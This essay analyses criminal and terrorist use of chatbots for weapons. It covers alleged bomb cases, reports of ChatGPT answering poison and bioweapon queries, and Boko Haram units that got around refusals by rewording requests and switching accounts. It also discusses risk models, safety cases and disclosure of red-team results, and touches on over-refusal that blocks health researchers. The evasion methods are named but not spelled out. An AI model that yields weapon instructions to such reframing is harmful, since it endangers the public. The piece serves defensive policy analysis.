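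If these allegations are right, Bartkus had access to materials and to Park, who had notes of his own. The chatbot may only have repeated what Park already knew, or it may have explained something that neither man understood. In the second case, their experiments would have let them check its advice. Wrong answers were a serious obstacle for the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but they matter less to people who can test them.

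Investigators could distinguish between these possibilities by comparing the chatbot's answers with Park's notes and the finished bomb. The comparison with the bomb may be impossible, because analysis of the blast site did not conclusively establish what the explosive contained. Neither the Department of Justice nor Ding and colleagues mention any refusal by the chatbot or any false purpose given to it.

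### Later bomb cases

In July 2025 federal authorities accused Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, of building seven bombs with guidance from AI and taking them to Manhattan to detonate. Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025), which relays an NBC News report, also says that he used "online guides". These guides may have been the AI's answers or separate websites. If they were websites, it is unclear how much the AI helped.

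India's National Investigation Agency makes a similar allegation in its case over a car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort that killed 11 people. According to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the agency says that Jasir Bilal Wani, whom it calls the "in-house engineer" of a militant group, used ChatGPT to research a rocket bomb, which is a different weapon from the car bomb. It also says that he tested devices in forests, and it describes his approach as "almost laboratory-grade". If so, he was much more capable than the beginners whom safeguards are most likely to stop.

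Some attacks linked to chatbots involved no weapon-making. The Irish Examiner reported that a 16-year-old in Finland allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at a school in May 2025. Even perfect safeguards on weapon-making information would not have prevented the stabbing.

### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Accounts differ on whether the total covers only summer 2025 or also the following year.

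Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and "judged some as deadly accurate", in the Journal's words. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, even high-school biology students could follow some of the instructions. The experts' judgement applies only to some exchanges, and nobody has published how many, although CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) could be read as saying that all of the hundreds who asked received workable answers.

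Expert review is better evidence of accuracy than the automatic grades in most jailbreak tests, but it still assesses only the text. A student who understands the instructions may be unable to carry them out, as most novices in the laboratory trial were. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports that any of the users made a weapon.

Some users used circuitous prompting. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber relays the claim that users could get past ChatGPT's limits by rewording their questions or making them more theoretical. Herald Business adds that OpenAI had found ChatGPT could stop following its rules in long conversations. It is unclear how many of the hundreds of users needed either method and how many asked directly.

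Their purposes are also mostly unknown. Pearl writes that the Journal strongly implies these were real uses of ChatGPT, not test exercises, but some of the users may still have been curious, writing fiction or seeing what the chatbot would do. In one case that looks more serious, a user received detailed instructions for a deadly poison and then expressed a wish to kill their parents, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). OpenAI's rule on revealed intent could not have helped, because the user revealed the intent only after getting the answer.

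### OpenAI's decisions and its reply

OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities about them. The Journal also reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the risk rating that autumn, The Decoder reports.

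It is reasonable to want fewer refusals, as the CDC's trouble with Claude during the hantavirus outbreak illustrates, but the lower rating is harder to defend. New tests might have shown that GPT-5 was less capable than OpenAI had feared, but the answers employees were finding would count against that conclusion. The Decoder gives no reason for the change, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had good evidence for it.

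OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. A spokesperson also said that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business. The bans are evidence that OpenAI can identify some such users, but they do not show how many it misses. Banning a user who has already received a detailed answer also does little to disrupt the attempt.

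Press accounts also disagree about other companies' chatbots. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* says that users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. Herald Business makes the stronger claim that Claude and Gemini are "similarly vulnerable". The requests alone don't support that claim, because a chatbot may well refuse a dangerous request.

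### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed evidence of deliberate evasion comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in the north-east of the country. They said both of the group's main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions wanted help designing bombs, repairing weapons, identifying captured equipment and planning attacks.

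The chatbots sometimes refused. Former members said trained users then worked around the restrictions, asked outside trainers for help or switched to another account. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, relaying a New York Times report, says users disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, which is circuitous prompting. But one former member, quoted by ADF Magazine, described simply asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer. Both accounts could be true, since the members used several chatbots over multiple years.

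Both factions set up special units that asked the chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives had held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

Two of the protections that work against a lone beginner are much weaker against such a unit. Only a few members have to learn how to get past refusals, because they can ask on behalf of everyone else. Suspending an account also achieves little if the unit has another one ready.

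Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that they had also seen extremists elsewhere exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A shared subscription's history mixes several people's requests, which makes it harder for a company to infer what any one of them intends.

It is less certain whether the answers made Boko Haram more dangerous. One former member said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. But foreign jihadists, whose networks have long passed on weapons skills, were training the group during the same period, so the improvement could have come from them as well as from chatbots. Most lower-ranking fighters could not use the tools themselves, so some interviewees may have been repeating what others told them. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim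 that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

Frequent use doesn't mean the advice was good, either. One faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump motorcycles over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Pearl says a reputable book on motorcycle technique would probably have helped as much.

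The interviews cover the factions of one movement, although The Decoder's title refers to "terrorist groups" in general. The movement's use of AI remains conventional, but some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons. The study is good evidence that a trained group could get past older safeguards, because members of rival factions gave similar accounts. The companies could check parts of those accounts against their records. The study does not test whether the same evasions would work against the latest safeguards.

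### Comparing the cases

| Case | Information sought | First refused? | Reframing? | Other sources of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Mainly explosives | Unclear; some answers came with warnings | Unclear | Military experience |
| Palm Springs | Explosives | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged accomplice with materials and notes |
| ChatGPT users in the Journal's report | Mostly poisons; some biological weapons | Unclear | By some users | Unclear |
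| Boko Haram | Explosives, weapon repair and attack planning | Sometimes | By trained users | Foreign trainers and combat experience |

The two cases with police and court records contain no clear evidence of circuitous prompting. The evidence for it comes from people's accounts of what users did, which show that it happens but not how often it was necessary.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

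Public cases can't be used to calculate how often chatbots help people make weapons, because they don't show how many people tried or how many of them got useful help.

Someone who gives up after a refusal, or loses interest after a wrong answer, usually leaves nothing for the police to find. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, the safeguards stop 990 of them, and two of the other ten build a bomb. The police see only the two bombers, both of whom got answers, so the safeguards appear to fail every time even though they stopped 99% of the people who asked.

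The companies hold the records that would show the other 998 people. Outsiders learned about the users in the Journal's report only because people familiar with the exchanges talked to reporters. Even the companies can't get a complete count from these records, because staff can count only the dangerous conversations they notice, and skilled circuitous prompting makes them less likely to notice one.

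Investigators also may never find a suspect's chats, and if they do, they may keep them out of public documents to protect a case or avoid spreading instructions. If they found the chats in half of the relevant cases and mentioned them in half of those, four public cases would imply about 16 in total. If both shares were one in five, the same four cases would imply 100. News coverage is selective too, since a chatbot makes an ordinary arrest more newsworthy. One example is the Talker News headline *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).

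The number of cases involving chatbots will probably rise as more people use chatbots, even if they provide no more help than other sources. If half of all adults asked chatbots their everyday questions, about half of all bomb makers would probably do so too, and police would find the conversations on their devices. A chatbot's presence in a case is therefore not evidence that it helped more than other sources would have.

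Investigators could make future cases much more informative without publishing anything dangerous. Once a case is closed, they could report how many requests the chatbot refused, whether the suspect lied about their purpose, and whether the finished weapon followed the chatbot's advice or another source.

### What companies have to report

As of late July 2026, no US federal statute required AI companies to report users who asked about making weapons, according to CybersecAsia. IBTimes UK makes the slightly more cautious claim that the law did not require reports of "most" such requests. The companies therefore set their own thresholds for reporting, such as OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk.

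Congress had probably not created a general duty by the end of the year. The Associated Press reported that in December, state and local prosecutors were still urging the companies to expand their safeguards and to refer serious threats to the police. Hassan was also proposing a reporting requirement.

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026. One from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats to the authorities, Digi.no reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. Reports of the most serious ones would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Companies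 that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

These bills address different problems. A report that a model can explain how to make a biological weapon might lead the government to demand better safeguards, but it would not necessarily identify anyone who had asked it to. Moran's bill, as Digi.no describes it, comes closest to a duty to report users.

A shooting in Canada shows why such a duty might help, although the case involved attack planning rather than weapon-making. The main suspect in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, had asked ChatGPT about gun violence, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. OpenAI staff had banned the account months before the attack without alerting the police. A report might have led officers to intervene, depending on what the messages contained and what the police already knew.

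The number of cases is a weak reason not to report the most serious ones to police. The Irish Examiner reported that Meta says it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about potential school attacks, though Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reporting a few hundred ChatGPT users worldwide would be on a similar scale. The harder problem is that many of those users may have done nothing wrong, and an unnecessary police visit is far worse for them than an unnecessary refusal.

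The threshold for reporting users therefore matters more than the duty to report them. A law that covered every question about poisons would expose toxicologists and novelists to investigation. A law that required both a dangerous request and a stated wish to hurt someone would spare nearly all of them and still cover the user who talked about killing their parents, but it would miss anyone who didn't state their purpose. It would also have to specify which country's police should receive a report, because many users are outside the United States.

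## How could the remaining risk be estimated?

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains with the safeguards in place. Neither jailbreak tests nor the known cases measure it directly, but one can estimate it by multiplying together the things that would all have to happen:

events a year = attempts a year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the answer is correct and complete × chance that the person could not have got it otherwise × chance that the person carries the plan through.

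An attempt here means one person's whole project, so the chance of getting past the safeguards covers every retry and rewording and is usually higher than the success rate for a single request. Each chance applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Invented value | Remaining after this step | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
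| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Company records |
| Gets past the safeguards | 0.3 | 300 | Jailbreak tests |
| Answer is correct and complete | 0.2 | 60 | Expert review |
| Could not have got it otherwise | 0.1 | 6 | Trials with a web-only group |
| Carries the plan through | 0.02 | 0.12 | Practical trials and past attacks |

At 0.12 events a year, about one attack every eight years would depend on a chatbot's answer. If we left out the chance that the person could not have got the answer otherwise, the estimate would be 1.2 attacks a year, ten times as many. That is the number of attacks in which police might find a useful chatbot answer, whether or not the attack depended on it.

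Expected harm is the number of events multiplied by their average severity, calculated separately for each kind of weapon. If homemade bombs accounted for the 0.12 events and killed ten people each, the expected toll would be 1.2 deaths a year. A biological attack with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 and a toll of a million would add an average of 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year there would be no deaths from such an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic for much the same reason.

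### How far off could the estimate be?

Suppose each of the four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If all four are too high by that much, the true figure is 0.12 / 3⁴, or about 0.0015 attacks a year, which is one in almost 700 years. If all four are too low by that much, it is 0.12 × 3⁴, or about 9.7 attacks a year, which is nearly one a month.

The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction if they are independent. If the 95% range for each probability is a factor of 3 either way, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the product is a factor of 9 either way. This range is still wide, from about 0.013 to 1.1 events a year.

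Jailbreak success rates help estimate only the chance of getting past the safeguards. Even if testers knew that chance exactly, the other three probabilities could still put the risk estimate anywhere from 0.0044 to 3.2. More red-teaming can therefore do little to settle how large the risk is, but it is much more useful for measuring how much a new safeguard reduces it. If a classifier cuts the chance of getting past from 0.3 to 0.03, the estimate falls tenfold whatever the other values are, as long as they don't change.

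These ranges also treat the 1,000 attempts as known, though that may be the most uncertain number. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described biological misuse and conventional weapons development that it had disrupted since December 2025. But it chose the most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical misuse, so nobody can work out a yearly rate from them.

### When the factors depend on one another

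Multiplying averages can give the wrong estimate when the same people do well at several steps. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are skilled, with a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 4% chance of carrying the plan through, while the unskilled half have chances of 10% and zero. The averages are still 30% and 2%, but the expected number of events rises from 0.12 to 0.2 because everyone who could carry the plan through is also more likely to get past the safeguards.

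Skilled people are also less likely to need a chatbot. If only 4% of them could not have got the answer without one, compared with 16% of the unskilled, the average is still 10%, but the result falls to 0.08. Dependence between the factors can therefore raise or lower the estimate, so it is safer to calculate the risk separately for each group of attackers.

The errors may also be correlated. An expert who overrates attackers' skill will probably overrate both their chance of getting past the safeguards and their chance of finishing. The true range would then be wider than a factor of 9.

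*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles dependence between risk factors with a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each factor for every state of the factors that influence it. The study models the risk with and without AI, draws random samples from the network, and calculates how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. The study concerns cyberattacks, but its method would also suit weapons.

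*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates probabilities through a structured survey. Experts investigate a question, discuss it, and each give a best guess and a confidence interval, which are then combined. The paper rejects a formula for calculating risk directly from test scores as infeasible because the links between them are too complex. The same experts estimate every number in a model, since thinking about one helps with the others, but a misconception they share can affect the whole model.

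### Safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs good grounds for believing that the risk is below some limit, but doesn't need an exact estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is below that limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how AI developers have adapted it.

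*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that a chatbot with safeguards does not raise the expected harm above a stated threshold. Three narrower claims support it: the chatbot could add that much risk only by helping novices along one route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route low enough, and the safeguards will stay in place. The developer has to support each claim with evidence.

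The evidence on safeguards is a curve for each red-team member that plots requests answered against time spent. Banning testers would interrupt their work, so the developer only tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The testers earn more for doing more damage, and they own no shares in the company, since owning shares might tempt them to go easy on it.

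An "uplift model" then turns time into risk. For any given situation,

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is just the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded chatbot minus the risk with no chatbot.

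Suppose ten people a year each spend 180 days on a project, and each would have a 1% chance of success without a chatbot. With an unrestricted chatbot the chance is 5% after 180 days and 2% after 120. If getting past the safeguards takes up 60 of the 180 days, each person gets only as far as an unrestricted user would in 120 days. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 a year without a chatbot, 0.5 with an unrestricted one and 0.2 with a safeguarded one. The safeguards have cut the uplift from 0.4 to 0.1. (These numbers are invented too.)

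Clymer and colleagues describe this as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose conservative versions of them. One important assumption is that safeguards reduce risk only by slowing attackers down. The model also assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long the answers take, which can make the uplift negative. If getting past the safeguards took 170 of the 180 days, attackers in the model would do worse than with no chatbot, although in reality most would go back to a search engine.

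The model still relies on expert judgement for the numbers that are hardest to estimate. The red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, but experts have to estimate how many people try, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed. These are mostly the same unknowns that dominate the simple product.

The safety case also has to hold after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness, or restrict access, within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because people partway through long projects needed time to benefit.

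The argument is much better suited to biological weapons than to guns or simple bombs, because someone who needs only a few answers and a weekend of work will have finished long before the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats for later work.

### What developers argued in 2026

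In its February report, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The argument resembles a safety case, but the rating is verbal, so an outsider can't compare it with a numerical limit.

Much of the argument depends on how long such a project takes. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on finding and closing universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It admits it can't be confident about this, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then work alone. It says its classifiers would still help in that case, partly because many jailbreaks seem to make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost little accuracy, which weakens the point about worse answers.

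Anthropic also reported a trial in which participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. With Claude Opus 4, the plans scored 63% on average, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for the control group. The ratio was 2.53, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections. Dividing both ends of the range by 25% gives ratios from 2 to 3, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway, which was sensible given how close the result was. Every plan contained critical failures, but the company did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report.

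The report distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. Reporting only marginal risk could be badly misleading. If five chatbots gave equally dangerous answers, withdrawing any one would change little, so each company could truthfully say that it added almost nothing.

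The claim that safeguards will stay in place needed more checking than it got. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed this in its August report and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

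The gap was therefore open when Anthropic published its February rating. The users were contractors, and the gap doesn't show that any of them sought dangerous information. But red-teaming would not have found the gap if the red team used a channel where the classifiers were working. A simpler check would be to test every channel daily with a harmless request that the classifiers should always block.

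Outside reviewers can find other kinds of weaknesses. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating. METR's review did not cover weapons, so it is not direct evidence about the weapons rating. The August report had no comparable review when it came out. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one but had not.

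### The disclosure problem

Outsiders can check a test of safeguards only if they know what the testers did, but publishing the prompts that worked would also give them to attackers. GAO withheld its prompts, and Anthropic could not verify the findings. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Walsh described "rigorous internal debate" at GAO over releasing the report even without the prompts, but thought that staying silent would mean ignoring the problem.

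The law can also hinder research into this risk. The International AI Safety Report warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties, according to ASIS International (2026).

Testers could still safely publish much of what readers need, including the model's version, the testers' experience, the number of tries, the hours spent and the share of answers that experts found correct. These details would let others judge the strength of the result without learning how to repeat it.

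Sharing the prompts confidentially with the developer is the quickest way to get a weakness fixed. GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company, so at least some exchange is possible. Anthropic arranges such sharing in advance through its bounty programme, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and use accounts whose activity Anthropic can monitor and train on.

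Confidential sharing leaves the developer to judge its own repair, and the developer may train the model to refuse those particular prompts without fixing the underlying problem. Testers could guard against this by sharing only half of their prompts and keeping the rest for a retest. If the updated model refused 48 of the 50 shared prompts but only 20 of the 50 withheld ones, it would have learned mainly to refuse the prompts it was trained on.

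### Evaluators inside the companies

A company could also let outsiders work inside it, so they can examine the evidence without making it public. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

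The arrangement is weaker where weapons expertise matters most. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs permission to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable for biology, but a company that can block a whole report can use that power to hide an embarrassing conclusion. A better rule would let the company remove dangerous details but leave the evaluator in control of the rating, the reasons for it and a description of each removal.

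OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The first assessments complement OpenAI's own safety cases and concern how models behave during training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence about customers seeking weapon instructions.

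The companies also choose the evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

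The most valuable thing evaluators could do inside a company to assess weapon risk is to sample conversations from its records and estimate how many people seriously seek weapon instructions. With the same access, they could also check whether the classifiers are running everywhere. The records would not show what people would have found elsewhere or whether they went on to build anything.

### Designing better studies

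Anthropic's planning trial compared web search with a chatbot whose safeguards were off, so it could not measure how much the safeguards prevent. A better design would give one group only web search, a second group an unrestricted chatbot and a third group the public version of the chatbot. Comparing the second group with the first would measure what the model could add to web search, and comparing the third with the first would measure what it still adds with the safeguards on.

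Safe trials use harmless tasks, which the safeguards would not block. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary maths questions, which suggests a way around this problem. A developer could similarly train a test copy of its chatbot and classifiers to treat some harmless but difficult craft as forbidden. Participants would then have to get past real safeguards to reach harmless information.

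Such trials need many participants. If 5% of people succeed with web search and 10% with a chatbot, a trial needs about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had groups of 77 and 76. Researchers should decide before they start what result would count as dangerous, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, and distinguish between an early warning from a quick test and a confirmed risk. They should repeat the trial as models change, with a new web-only group each time, because search engines change too.

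Even a large trial couldn't measure the final risk directly. In the invented example, the chatbot makes the difference in about 1.2 of every 10,000 attempts, too rarely for any trial to detect. Researchers have to test easier tasks and then judge how much harder a real weapon would be to make. But results from one setting may not apply in another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, described this problem as very difficult in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Testing several tasks of increasing difficulty would help researchers see whether the chatbot's advantage grows or disappears as the work gets harder.
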